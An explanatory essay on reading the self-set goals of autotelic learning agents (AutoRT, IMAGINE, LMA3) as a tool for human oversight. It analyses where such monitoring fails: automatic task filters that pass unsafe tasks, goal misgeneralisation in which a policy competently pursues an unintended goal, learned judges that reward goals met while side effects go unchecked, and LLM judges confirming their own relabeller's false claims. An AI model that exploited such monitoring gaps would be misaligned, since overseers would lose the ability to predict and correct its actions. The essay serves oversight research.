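# Reading the goals that autonomous learning agents set for themselves as a means of oversight

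## Agents that set their own goals, and what there is to read

An autotelic agent is a learning program, sometimes controlling a robot, that invents its own goals and practises them. The name comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). The idea comes from developmental robotics, a field that models machine learning on the way children learn. A small child with no instructions will stack cups, knock them over and try a taller stack, and after a year of this can do many things that nobody set out to teach. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) brings together the various attempts to build such machines in one framework.

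An autotelic agent produces a sequence of goals, called its goal stream, and a log of that stream is a goal record. If a person can read the entries, the record gives engineers advance notice of what the agent is about to attempt, which they rarely get from a learning machine. The need for this notice is clearest in open-ended learning. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) calls a process open-ended if it keeps producing, over an unlimited time, things that an observer considers new. Most of such a system's goals do not exist beforehand, so nobody can approve them in advance, and an overseer has to read them as they appear.

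### Goals in reinforcement learning

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each moment the agent observes the state of its surroundings, *s*, and takes an action, *a*. A reward function then assigns a number to the resulting change. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward over a whole attempt, or episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the standard setup, an engineer writes a single reward function, which defines the task. A robot that earns a point for every clean plate on the rack learns either to put clean plates there or to earn the points some other way.

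An autotelic agent needs many tasks and has to supply them itself, so it uses a family of reward functions, one for each goal, instead of a single one. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*). Here *z* is a compact representation of the goal, such as a sentence, a set of coordinates, a picture or a list of numbers. *R* is the goal-achievement function, which rewards the agent according to its progress toward the goal. The policy takes *z* as an extra input, so the same network with the same weights pursues a different goal when *z* changes. Researchers call this a goal-conditioned policy and write it π(*a* | *s*, *z*), the probability of action *a* in state *s* when the goal is *z*.

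Under this definition, a goal needs both a sentence and a test of success. Colas and colleagues add that *R* and the policy both give *z* its meaning, because *R* determines what counts as success and the policy determines what the agent does in response. An overseer who reads *z* adds a third interpretation, based on ordinary English. The definition doesn't require the three to agree, and much of what can go wrong with reading goals comes from differences between them.

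### One goal, step by step

An imaginary household robot runs the loop that Colas and colleagues describe. It starts by looking through its camera, which shows a mug on the counter, an empty sink and an open bin beside the counter. An engineer who wants a full log can save the image and the time.

Next the goal sampler, the part of the agent that proposes or selects goals, produces a sentence such as "put the mug in the sink". Simple samplers draw goals at random. Others favour goals of intermediate difficulty, goals unlike those the agent has tried before, or goals the agent has recently been getting better at. The log can record the sentence, the goals the sampler rejected, and any score it gave each goal. The agent has not yet acted on the goal, so a person who objects to it can delete or replace it.

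The policy receives the sentence and the camera image, then issues several hundred motor commands, which the log can also record. The log should include the goal exactly as the policy received it, since software in between may have rephrased it or turned it into numbers. Suppose the grip then fails and the mug drops into the bin.

The robot stores the episode in its memory and may attach a different goal to it before learning from it. This is hindsight relabelling, which means training on past behaviour as if the agent had been pursuing another goal. The episode teaches little as a failed attempt to put the mug in the sink, but it is a successful example of putting the mug in the bin. In the pseudocode that Colas and colleagues give, the memory keeps only states and actions, and goals are added back during training. An engineer therefore has to log the substituted goal separately from the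 one the sampler proposed.

*R* then scores the episode under whichever goal is now attached to it, giving zero if the goal is the sink and one if it is the bin. The useful entry at this step is the score, together with the version of *R* that produced it.

In the last step, the policy shifts towards the movements that scored well, and the sampler updates its estimate of which goals are worth proposing. If *R* is a learned network, it changes too, and the same six words may stand for a slightly different test next month, so the version number is worth keeping. The robot then looks at the kitchen again and the loop restarts.

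Few real systems learn every one of these parts. Colas and colleagues call any agent that selects its own goals autotelic, but most of the agents in their survey rely on goal representations or achievement functions that engineers wrote in advance. This helps an overseer, because a hand-written *R* is code that a person can read next to the goal.

### The case for reading goals

The sentence about the mug is six words long, and an overseer can read it before the agent acts. The resulting behaviour involves hundreds of motor commands and perhaps a minute of video, which are only available in full once the mug is in the bin. An overseer who dislikes a goal can also block or reword it immediately, whereas changing what a trained policy does usually means training it again.

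AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system, did something close to this with a fleet of real robots, sending them around offices, kitchens and cafeterias for about seven months to collect practice data. One model describes the camera's view in words, and a language model then proposes tasks for the robot as text (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024, *AutoRT*). In a separate prompt, a language model checks each task against a written list of rules, the "robot constitution", and either rejects it or assigns it a method of execution. The policies that moved the arms did not learn inside this loop, so AutoRT is autotelic only in its choice of goals. Those goals were still readable, and the team counted the results of reading them.

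Across 64 scenes the system proposed 259 tasks, of which the researchers judged that 31 should not go ahead. The automatic filter rejected 17 of the 31. The other 14 went to the human operators who steer the arm by remote control, and they refused them all. The filter also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, a loss most overseers would accept. These figures are good evidence that someone can stop a bad goal when it is written down, but they don't show that an automatic filter is enough, since nearly half of the unsuitable tasks got past it and were stopped only because they went to human operators.

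The same experiments tested the effect of editing the prompts without retraining any model. The team arranged scenes full of things a robot ought to leave alone (lifelike toy animals, sharp objects, people) and varied only the prompt text. With no rules in the task-writing prompt and no filter, 9 of 50 proposed tasks were both safe and feasible. Adding the constitution to that prompt raised the count to 35 of 50. When the filter had the constitution as well, 30 tasks survived, of which 25 were acceptable. The other five were tasks the robot should not have attempted, and Ahn and colleagues conclude that some human supervision remains necessary.

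### What the weights offer instead

The alternative is to look inside the policy. This is difficult because a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, carry no labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, traces the difficulty to training, in which people design how a network learns but leave open what it learns. The survey uses the term "interpretability gap" for the resulting difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

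Goal-conditioned policies add another obstacle, because the weights encode the agent's response to every goal, while the current goal arrives as an input. Someone who could read the mug robot's weights perfectly would know what it does when the goal is the sink and what it does when the goal is the bin, but would still have to look at *z* to find out which goal it has now.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports a small, discouraging test of whether goals can currently be read from a network's weights. Up to 1,000 simple networks were each trained on one of two artificial tasks, and classifiers were then trained to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Given enough networks for a fair statistical test, the classifiers did no better than chance. The paper concludes that weights do not directly encode goals.

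Two synthetic tasks are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and newer results count against it. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), researchers gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the weights of networks trained on Atari video games, with a description of the inputs and actions but no list of candidate games. Claude named the right game for three networks out of four. It did this partly by reading the weights. It identified the bytes of game memory to which each network was most sensitive, and its choice matched the researchers' own calculation almost exactly. Claude then relied on recall to connect those bytes to Breakout, since published notes already record which byte holds the position of the ball.

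*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) finds a similar dependence on outside help. Reading the weights of a small game-playing network mostly means reading its input layer, and in the original experiments those inputs came with labels for the agent, the moving objects, the reward targets and the obstacles. Even with labels, the model reading the weights for a Whac-A-Mole game wrongly concluded that the agent collected moles by stepping on them and avoided the whacking action. Weights can therefore reveal something about an agent's goals when a person has already named the parts, but a reader can still get the point of the game wrong. A goal written as a sentence already names its parts, so a reader doesn't need separate labels.

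### Four conditions for a goal record to inform

An overseer can't trust a goal just because it is written as a sentence. Four conditions must hold before an overseer can learn from a goal record what the agent is doing. These conditions are inferred from the steps of the loop, and none of the papers above reports them as a finding.

First, the recorded goal must be the one that the policy receives and is trained on. Relabelling, which stores an agent's experience under a different goal, puts this in doubt. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses to the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. On a toy problem of flipping bits to match a target string, a standard learning method could handle strings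 of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 bits with it. On simulated robot-arm tasks, one of the two best settings stored each step of experience once with its original goal and four more times with goals taken from states the agent reached later in the episode, so four out of five stored steps carried a goal that the agent never set.

A newer method, described in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), uses every step to train a network on every goal in a fixed set, regardless of which goal the agent was following at the time. In a version of the game Craftax, the set contains 512 goals. The paper compares this to walking past the dentist on the way to the supermarket, and so learning the way to the dentist without ever meaning to go there. The agent can likewise stumble on a hard goal while attempting another, and later reach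 it on command. A record of proposed goals may therefore accurately list everything the agent attempted but omit much of what it has learned to do. The mug robot, for example, might have learned to throw crockery away even if its record shows only goals involving sinks. An engineer can address this for a fixed set by logging the whole set once, but an agent that keeps inventing goals has no such set.

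The reader's understanding of a goal must also match what the goal-achievement function *R* rewards. A goal is legible if a person can correctly predict from it what would count as reaching it. "Put the mug in the sink" is underspecified if *R* gives the same reward for a broken mug, because the wording fits several outcomes that the overseer would judge differently. IMAGINE, an agent that writes its goals as short sentences, at least gives the reader somewhere to start. RIG, DIAYN and Director store their goals as vectors, lists of numbers with no wording attached, and a person learns very little from reading a log of them.

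The policy then has to pursue the goal. If it is incompetent, the record of goals is a less reliable guide to what it does. According to Ahn and colleagues, the scripted grasping routine that ran most of AutoRT's episodes succeeded 21% of the time, so most of the goals in that record were never achieved. Such failures are fairly easy to spot. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to spot, because the policy competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. This happened with agents in the video game CoinRun and with some language-conditioned robots. During training, such a policy can pass every test that *R* sets and leave a record that looks perfect.

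Finally, someone has to read the record in time to act. In AutoRT, one person supervised three to five mobile robots, and the fleet ran about 77,000 episodes in seven months, or roughly 360 a day. A small team could easily read 360 short sentences a day. But most agents are faster than a robot arm, and an agent in simulation can finish an episode before anyone has read its goal. Logging every relabelled goal, so that the record matches the training, multiplies the reading several times over.

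### Which goals, and why those

Even if all four conditions hold, the record shows which goals the sampler chose but not why it chose them. This gap is easy to see in MAGELLAN, an agent built on a language model, because its goals are plain-language instructions and its method of choosing among them is explicit. The agent estimates its current chance of success on each goal and compares that with its estimate from some time earlier. It then samples goals in proportion to the absolute difference, called absolute learning progress (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025, *MAGELLAN*).

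Because the sampler uses absolute progress, a goal on which the agent has gone from 20% to 50% gets the same priority as one on which it has fallen from 50% to 20%. The designers chose this so that the agent would return to skills it is forgetting. The sampler also makes some of its choices at random, from all of them at the start of training to one in five by the end. If a household robot with this sampler proposes "slice the bread" every morning for a week, it may be getting better at slicing, getting worse, or choosing the goal at random. An overseer would want to respond differently to each case, but can't tell them apart from the goal alone. Logging the estimates beside the goals would distinguish improvement from forgetting, but it wouldn't explain why the estimates changed, because they come from a neural network whose weights are as unlabelled as the policy's.

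## IMAGINE: goals written as short sentences

IMAGINE is an early autotelic agent whose goals are short English sentences, such as "grasp red cat". Colas, Karch and colleagues described it in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020). They built it without a pretrained language model because they wanted an agent that starts with no knowledge of words or of what it can do in its world. Later agents use such a model to judge goals. IMAGINE is cruder but easier to examine, because its goals are at most four words long and the paper reports how well most of the learned parts work.

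### A small world and a partner who describes it

The agent is a hand in a flat, square world called Playground. It can move around and grasp or release an object. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, water and food. Animals grow if the agent brings them water or food, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows. The agent receives each object's type, colour, size and position as numbers, but these don't indicate that a cactus is a plant or a lamp is furniture. It has to learn the categories from the sentences it receives.

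A simple program, called the social partner, stands in for a parent. At the start of an episode, the agent passes its goal to the partner, which sets up the scene. If the goal names an object, the partner includes one, and if the goal begins with "grow", it adds a supply. It fills the remaining places with random objects. When the episode ends, the partner outputs every sentence it has that is now true, such as "you grasp red door". The agent drops the "you" and keeps "grasp red door" as a goal it can set itself later. The partner never gives the agent instructions or rewards.

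A fixed grammar generates the sentences. "Go" takes one of nine zones ("go bottom left"), while "grasp" and "grow" take an object or a category, usually with a colour or the word "any". The grammar covers the 256 goals achievable in Playground. The researchers kept 64 of these out of the partner's repertoire for testing, which left 192 for training. Forty-eight of the test goals ask for a plant or a "living thing" to grow, so the agent hears about growing animals and grasping plants, but never about growing a plant.

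### New goals from swapped words

The goal sampler forms goals the partner has never stated, using a rule that doesn't require understanding the sentences. It finds two known sentences that differ in a single word and treats those two words as equivalent. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" and "grow" equivalent. The sampler then swaps equivalent words in other known sentences, turning "grasp green tree" into the new goal "grow green tree". The paper calls this imagination. Once imagination begins, the sampler draws known and imagined goals with equal probability.

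The same rule also produces nonsense. "Any" and "red" can fill the same slot, so "grasp any blue thing" becomes "grasp red blue thing". "Lion" and "lamp" can both follow "grasp red", so "grow red lion" becomes "grow red lamp". Before the agent has heard any sentences, it has no words to swap and uses random vectors as goals, so the first entries in its log would have no wording.

### How a sentence gets its working meaning

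Two learned parts connect a sentence to the agent's behaviour. The language encoder is a small network that processes the sentence word by word and turns it into *z*, a list of 100 numbers. The policy receives this list instead of the words. The goal-achievement function *R* takes the same list and the state of the scene, and outputs whether the scene satisfies the goal.

*R* works object by object. The numbers in *z* determine a weight between zero and one for each feature of an object, such as its colour or its change in size since the episode began. A network then turns the weighted features of object *i* into a score *rᵢ*, and the scores combine as follows:

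*R* = 1 if *rᵢ* > 0.5 for at least one object, and *R* = 0 otherwise.

"Grow any animal" thus needs only one animal in the scene to grow.

*R* learns from the partner's descriptions. After each episode, the sentences the partner said count as true of the final scene, and every other sentence the agent knows counts as false. The encoder trains alongside *R*, in updates every 1,200 episodes, so the numbers that encode a sentence can change during training while its words stay the same. *R* gets no examples of sentences the partner never says, so it can score "grow green tree", for example, only by extrapolating from sentences about growing animals and grasping trees.

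### Results

In the main experiments, Colas and colleagues trained ten agents in each condition, each with a different random seed, and measured success on each goal over 30 episodes. Average success on the training goals, in scenes new to the agents, was 0.95. On the test goals, it was 0.76 for agents that imagined goals and 0.51 for agents that did not. The standard deviation was 0.1 in both groups, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

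The 0.51 is roughly what one would expect from an agent that has never practised growing plants, because it treats them like animals and brings food as often as water, and food never makes them grow. An agent that imagines "grow green tree" can practise, using *R* to score its attempts. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity Driven Exploration* (2020), also published the paper's anonymous reviews. One reviewer suggests that imagination helps because an *R* that can handle new sentences is easier to learn than a policy that can.

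The gain depended on the policy also handling the scene object by object. When the researchers used a policy that took in the whole scene at once, success on the test goals was 0.15 with imagination and 0.17 without. The quality of the imagined sentences also mattered. When the researchers mixed in more random strings of words, the improvement on test goals was no longer statistically significant. Another NeurIPS reviewer was enthusiastic about the experiments but objected that Playground allows few kinds of interaction and uses very constrained language. These conditions make an agent's goals unusually easy to read.

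### The log late in training

The agent hears all 192 training sentences early on, so its set of imagined goals soon stops changing. The final set has 136 sentences that the partner never says. The table shows the mix of goals a reader could expect in 100 log entries if half the targets come from the imagined set and each imagined sentence is equally likely.

| Kind of goal | Example | Different sentences | Entries per 100 |
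|---|---|---|---|
| Heard from the partner | grasp red door | 192 | 50 |
| Imagined and achievable | grow green tree | 56 | 21 |
| Imagined, asks furniture or a supply to grow | grow red lamp | 56 | 21 |
| Imagined, directions outside the grammar | go right top | 12 | 4 |
| Imagined and ungrammatical | grasp red blue thing | 12 | 4 |

Colas and colleagues report that 45% of imagined goals are achievable. If half of all targets are imagined, about 27% of the entries in the log (0.5 × 0.55) are goals that the agent cannot achieve. In the table, 56 of the 136 imagined goals are achievable, or 41%, which raises the unachievable share of the log to 29%. The published 45% matches the table if one leaves out the 12 ungrammatical sentences.

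The log is at least quick to read. The paper places the half-way point of training at 48,000 episodes, so a full run produces close to 100,000 entries, but these contain only 328 different sentences, which a person could read in half an hour. Since the swapping rule is mechanical, an engineer who knows the partner's repertoire could print the list before training starts.

### Impossible goals that still predict behaviour

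Most of the impossible entries are still worth reading. "Grow red lamp" can't succeed, but it suggests that the agent will try to carry water or food to a lamp. The partner makes this easier by placing a red lamp and a supply in the scene in response to the sentence. On the project's web page, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) show a video of an agent trying to grow furniture and call such goals "crazy".

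Besides providing a video, the researchers counted how often agents brought supplies to furniture or to other supplies. Agents that imagined goals did this more than agents that did not. The researchers also trained a comparison group whose imagined goals were all achievable, using a filter that removed sentences such as "grow red lamp". This group did as well on the test goals as ordinary IMAGINE agents, but it showed no increase in carrying supplies to furniture, so the impossible sentences seem to have caused the behaviour. However, the count includes every such delivery, whatever goal the agent had at the time, so it doesn't give the proportion of "grow red lamp" episodes in which the agent went to the lamp.

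For an overseer, the attempt can matter more than the outcome. A household robot that pours water over a lamp to make it grow is dangerous even though the lamp will not grow, and an automatic check that ignored impossible goals as harmless would miss the danger. The filtered group is also a small, unplanned experiment in oversight. Removing a class of sentences from the agent's goals removed the increase in the corresponding behaviour, without any change to the design of the reward function or the policy.

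Some impossible goals are less useful for predicting what the agent will do. A reader can predict almost nothing from "Go left right", and the project page calls goals of this kind "meaningless". "Go right top" might send the agent to the top right corner or somewhere else. These two kinds of goal make up 24 of the 80 impossible sentences. The other 56 are all about growing something, which suggests that the agent will deliver supplies.

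Later work tried to spend less training time on impossible goals. Colas and colleagues had suggested favouring goals on which the agent is making progress, and Gaven and colleagues did this with MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text-only world built on Playground. In their experiments 80% of the goals were impossible, often because of the scene rather than the wording. For example, "Grow lion" is impossible in a scene without water, because the agent needs water to obtain plants first. An engineer could not tell from a log of the sentences alone which attempts were hopeless, so the scene would have to be recorded as well.

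MAGELLAN learned to tell most impossible goals from achievable ones, although it wrongly classified a few goals about growing carnivores as impossible. Late in training, its sampler still made one choice in five at random. Even if it picked impossible goals only in those random choices, about 16% of its targets (0.2 × 0.8) would have been impossible.

### The same sentence, a different behaviour

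Agents can change how they pursue a goal such as "Grow any plant" while the log records it in the same words. When the researchers first tested agents on this kind of goal, before they began imagining goals, the agents brought plants food and water about equally often. After the agents had started setting such goals for themselves, they brought mostly water.

The change came mainly from *R*. *Vygotskian Autotelic AI*, a blog post about the work (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2021), explains that the policy had wrongly extended the rule for animals to plants, but *R* could still detect whether a plant had grown. Only water earned a reward, so training shifted the policy towards water. The partner also helped a little, because it supplies water rather than food when the goal is to grow a plant.

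A person who reads "grow any plant" would expect success to mean that a plant gets bigger, and the learned test, *R*, rewarded exactly that. The goal is legible by this standard, but it doesn't specify the method, so an overseer who cared about wasted food could not have told from the log whether the agent was still wasting it.

*R* does not always match the English so well. In a separate test, the researchers trained it on 50,000 recorded episodes and measured its F1 score, which runs from zero to one and falls with both false alarms and misses. It scored 0.98 on the training goals and 0.64 (standard deviation 0.22) on the test goals. Part of the shortfall comes from eight goals about flowers, a word the agent had never heard. But if the score is a plain average over goals, the other 56 would average only about 0.73 even if all eight scored zero.

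The learned test is therefore least reliable on sentences the partner never used, including the achievable goals the agent made up. An overseer has the most reason to read those goals because nobody chose them. If *R* had learned to accept any movement of a plant as growth, the log would still have contained "grow any plant", but the policy would have learned to push plants around. The partner would not have corrected this, because it never uses sentences about growing plants.

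An engineer can check part of the meaning by looking at the feature weights inside *R*. In the examples Colas and colleagues show, which come from a single trained agent, "grow" goals put weight on the change in an object's size, as they should. The weights for nouns are harder to follow. For a goal about a dog, the network suppresses the feature for dogs and highlights the features for everything else, so a low value identifies the right object. Colas and colleagues concede that this may not be intuitive for people.

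### Goals that shape the policy without appearing as targets

A log of targets would also leave out most of the goals used in training. When IMAGINE trains the policy, it gives each stored step of experience a substitute goal, which is either a known sentence or an imagined one. It scans 40 candidates for each step and, with probability one half, gives priority to a goal that *R* classifies as satisfied in the scene. This is a form of hindsight relabelling in which the agent's learned function helps choose the label.

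An episode logged as "grasp red cat" may thus help to teach the agent "grow any plant", if the agent happened to water a cactus on the way. The agent runs as six parallel copies, and after every two episodes each copy trains on 50 batches of 256 stored steps. Two targets in the log are therefore followed by training on 12,800 steps per copy, each with a goal attached. The logged target affects which experience the agent collects, and the substitute goals used in relabelling then determine what it learns from that experience.

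This omission is less serious in IMAGINE than it sounds, because targets and substitutes come from the same lists. Someone who has read all 328 sentences has read every goal the policy can train on, and lacks only how often each one is used. A running count for each sentence, with the rewards that *R* gave, would be easy to keep and would supply most of the missing information.

Even a complete tally of the agent's goals would not list everything it can do. In one variant, the researchers randomly discarded half of the goals that the agents would have imagined. On goals about growing plants, the agents did about as well on the discarded goals as on the ones they had kept, and better on both than agents without imagination. They had learned to achieve goals that never appeared as targets or substitutes. The designers wanted this kind of generalization, since an agent that had to practise every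 sentence separately would learn slowly. But it also means that an overseer who deletes "grow blue cactus" from the list does little to stop the agent from learning to grow one if "grow red cactus" stays on it.

### The claim about safer robots

In their broader impact statement, Colas and colleagues write that their work makes it easier for people to intervene in a robot's learning, which they believe is "a key step towards more explainable and safer autonomous robots". They are referring mainly to the partner's descriptions, and only indirectly to the log of goals. They argue that people find it easier to comment on what a machine has just done than to write instructions for it, especially when nobody yet knows what the machine can do.

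Some of their results support this. Agents that imagined goals and had a partner in only 10% of episodes did as well on the test goals as agents with a full-time partner and no imagination. That would still be a lot of work for a person, because a tenth of a run is nearly 10,000 episodes, and in this condition the partner lists every true sentence in its repertoire after each episode it attends. When the partner instead gave only one true and one false description per episode, imaginative agents again roughly matched unimaginative agents with full feedback. Each comparison used five seeds, and the partner was always a program that made no mistakes. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why the researchers had not tried inaccurate descriptions. This matters for safety because the partner's sentences train *R*, so its errors would become part of what the goals mean to the agent.

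The test results also show how little control the partner has. It never mentioned growing plants, but the agent learned to grow them anyway, so leaving an outcome unmentioned doesn't rule it out. The researchers count this as success because they built imagination to take the agent beyond what its partner describes. A partner who hoped the agent would never think of a particular outcome would see it differently. Descriptions can draw the agent's attention to an outcome, but the experiments include no equivalent way to warn it away from one.

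The claim about explanation is better supported. Before the agent moves, the sentences usually identify an object and an action. They don't specify the method, and for imagined goals they are a less dependable guide to what *R* will reward. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) gives a similarly mixed assessment. Its checklist of features that a teachable agent should have credits IMAGINE with "task-based transparency" but not with transparency based on social communication. Two of IMAGINE's creators, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, helped write the paper.

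Sigaud and colleagues also argue that people could make autotelic agents useful by influencing how the agents represent their goals or choose among them. In IMAGINE, a person could exert this kind of control by acting as the partner, who hears every goal before the episode begins and has to supply the objects for it. The person could decline to provide the lamp or the water, for example. In the published experiments the partner grants every request, and nobody tested how the agent would respond to a refusal.

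## LMA3: goals written and judged by a language model

IMAGINE's goals were at most four words long, and a small learned network decided whether the agent had reached them. Three years later, two of the same researchers and three new colleagues used a large language model both to write the goals and to judge whether the agent had reached them. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) described the new agent, LMA3 ("language model augmented autotelic agent"), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*. It ran on an early version of ChatGPT that newer models have long since surpassed, so its error rates are out of date, but engineers still use the basic design of having a language model write tasks and then check the results.

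### A kitchen made of text

The agent acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It is given a description of the room but no list of goals, and it replies with commands such as "take knife". Each episode lasts 25 steps and starts with the kitchen in the same state.

ChatGPT does three jobs, each with its own prompt. After an episode, the relabeller reads the log of commands and results and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. It can ignore the goal the agent was pursuing. The judge reads the same log and decides whether the agent reached the goal it was pursuing, its subgoals, and each goal on the relabeller's list. The researchers added this last check because the relabeller might describe things that never happened.

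For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent picks a goal at random from those that the relabeller has listed and the judge has confirmed. After that, the goal generator receives the previous episode's log and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached, and it writes a larger goal with two to four subgoals from that list.

The agent's policy is a dictionary rather than a neural network. It pairs the wording of each goal with the shortest known sequence of commands that achieves it. To pursue a goal with several subgoals, the agent looks up each one and runs the sequences in order. One time in five it stops the last sequence early, and it fills any remaining steps with random commands, favouring those it has rarely used. This method works only because the kitchen never changes. The researchers chose it to limit calls to ChatGPT, which still came to about 550,000 and cost roughly $4,400.

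The dictionary is useful to an overseer because, unlike a neural policy, it lists the exact commands that the agent would issue for a goal. Anyone worried about "hide an object", which the paper gives as an example of a more abstract goal, could look up those commands.

### Nine thousand goals

LMA3 found about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes, including "slice a yellow potato", "refrigerate the yellow apple" and "waste food". A reader who gets through IMAGINE's 328 sentences in half an hour would need about 14 hours to read LMA3's goals at the same pace.

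Many of the goals are synonyms, so the researchers also measured variety in the opening verbs. They borrowed a formula from ecology, where it measures the diversity of species:

*D*^*q* = (Σ *pₛ*^*q*)^(1/(1−*q*))

Here *pₛ* is the share of goals that begin with verb *s*. With *q* = 0 the formula counts the verbs, and as *q* approaches 1 it gives less weight to rare ones. An agent that uses four verbs equally often scores 4 on both measures. If one verb begins 97% of its goals and three others begin 1% each, it scores 4 with *q* = 0 and about 1.2 as *q* approaches 1. Even the second measure can mislead, because it counts "grab" and "pick up" as different verbs.

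The researchers then removed parts of the system and ran each version five times. Removing step-by-step reasoning from the prompts sharply reduced the diversity of goals. Removing the goal generator made little difference, since nearly all of its larger goals were recipes. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the narrow kitchen setting.

The wording of the relabeller's prompt had a more lasting effect. Replacing 11 plain examples, such as "roast a white onion", with more elaborate ones, such as "find out whether the keyholder has something on it", made the agent's goals more varied and abstract. A few sentences written by people influenced thousands of goals, so a reader of the goal record would need the prompt to understand why the goals look as they do.

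As with IMAGINE, the record left out things the agents had learned. The researchers wrote 69 test goals, mostly about picking up, cutting and cooking ingredients. When they searched the agents' stored sequences with a program that recognised these goals perfectly, they found that LMA3 could achieve 98% of them. Its score was lower before the search because the relabeller had sometimes described other parts of an episode and omitted the relevant one.

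### Errors that the dictionary keeps

The researchers tested the judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on 100 trajectories, or records of complete attempts. The judge accepted 9% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes. The sample contained 44 failures, so it wrongly accepted four, and the 95% confidence interval for that error rate is about 4% to 21%. The paper gives no error rate for the relabeller.

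The reliability of the judge's acceptances also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The agent succeeded in 56 of the 100 trajectories, and about 93% of the judge's acceptances were correct. If the agent had succeeded in only 10% of trajectories, with the same judge error rates, just 53% of acceptances would have been correct.

The learning method can also make a false acceptance permanent. Suppose the judge accepts a sequence that skips a necessary step. That sequence is probably shorter than a correct one, so the dictionary keeps it and discards the correct one.

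A mistake in the relabeller's prompt shows another way for this to happen. One worked example lists step 84 as the step by which the agent had cut a potato, but in the accompanying log the agent picks up the potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85. Because the agent stores commands only up to the completion step, a mistake like this would create an entry for cutting a potato that stops before the potato is cut, unless the judge corrected the number.

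### One goal, several endings

Even a judge that made no such mistakes would have to interpret the goal. In one published example, the goal generator produced a goal to "serve a meal" of roasted, sliced yellow potato and fried, diced green apple. Its subgoals were to dice and fry the apple, slice the potato, and cook the potato in the oven, but none involved serving anything.

The table lists some ways the episode could end. The verdicts are predicted from the judge's prompt, which asks only whether and when the agent achieved each goal.

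| How the episode ends | Overseer's likely verdict | Judge's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The food is on the counter, cut and cooked as described | Accept | Reward |
| The food is ready, but the agent is still holding it | Reject, since nobody can eat it yet | Reward, since every subgoal is complete |
| The food is on the seat of a dining chair | Reject, or ask for a plate | Reward |
| The food is on the counter, and all the other ingredients are in the trash can | Reject | Reward |

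The chair is less far-fetched than it looks, because another of the generator's published goals was to assemble a meal "on a dining chair".

The chair and the food in the agent's hands are problem cases because "serve" has no clear boundary. An engineer can fix this with a threshold or a ruling on borderline cases, such as counting food as served once it is on the counter. LMA3's prompts contain one such fix, a worked example for the judge in which "several" ingredients means at least two. An overseer who reads "cook several ingredients" might expect four, so the ruling should be recorded beside the goal.

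The agent did serve the meal, but the goal lacks a side constraint, a condition on what the agent must leave alone. Defining "serve" more precisely would not have kept the ingredients out of the trash can. The fix is to specify what must stay the same and compare the kitchen before and after. Nobody can list everything worth protecting, so a general rule such as "leave everything else as you found it" is a sensible default.

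A stricter test of success doesn't supply a constraint that the goal leaves out. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained agents in ScienceWorld, another text game, where the agent reaches a goal if a given phrase appears word for word in the description of the room. Success doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but if the goal asks for steam without mentioning the stove, the agent can make steam in any way it finds.

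Other goals are unclear because what they refer to depends on context. "Use the oven for the second time", from the relabeller's prompt, is clear only if the reader knows when the counting started. "Refrigerate the yellow apple" is clear in CookingWorld, but a real kitchen may have several yellow apples. The engineer can leave the wording of these goals unchanged but should log the time, the scene and an identifier for each object they refer to.

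### One model writing and judging

The relabeller and the judge are the same model with different prompts, so they may misread a log in the same way. Suppose that 20 of every 100 descriptions from the relabeller are false. If the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the relabeller's, a judge with LMA3's error rates would confirm about 73 of the true descriptions and two of the false ones. If it shared all of the relabeller's mistakes, it would confirm all 20 false descriptions, and more than a fifth of the confirmed descriptions would be false. Both records would look equally reliable to a reader, and the published test of the judge doesn't show which case is closer to the truth for LMA3.

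The paper's list of discovered goals includes "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish", which suggests that the problem is real. The test goals cover seven ingredients, only two of which are potatoes, one red and one yellow. "Three types" might mean whole, sliced and diced. But if it means three varieties, as it ordinarily would, the relabeller described something impossible and the judge apparently confirmed it.

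*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with a checker for agents that use websites. When a language model wrote the success criteria and applied them in a single call, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. The researchers now have the model write the criteria from the task alone, before it sees the agent's behaviour.

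LMA3 uses separate language-model calls, but the relabeller writes its goals to describe behaviour it has already seen. Those goals will fit the behaviour, so they are weak evidence that the agent can do what it sets out to do. A goal record should therefore mark whether the model wrote each goal before or after the episode. The paper's figures for how well agents master the goals they discover have a similar weakness because they rely on the same judge.

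### How reliable newer judges are

Researchers have since tested language-model judges on much larger collections of human-labelled attempts. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 attempts by web agents. For every judge, at least 30% of the attempts it accepted were failures.
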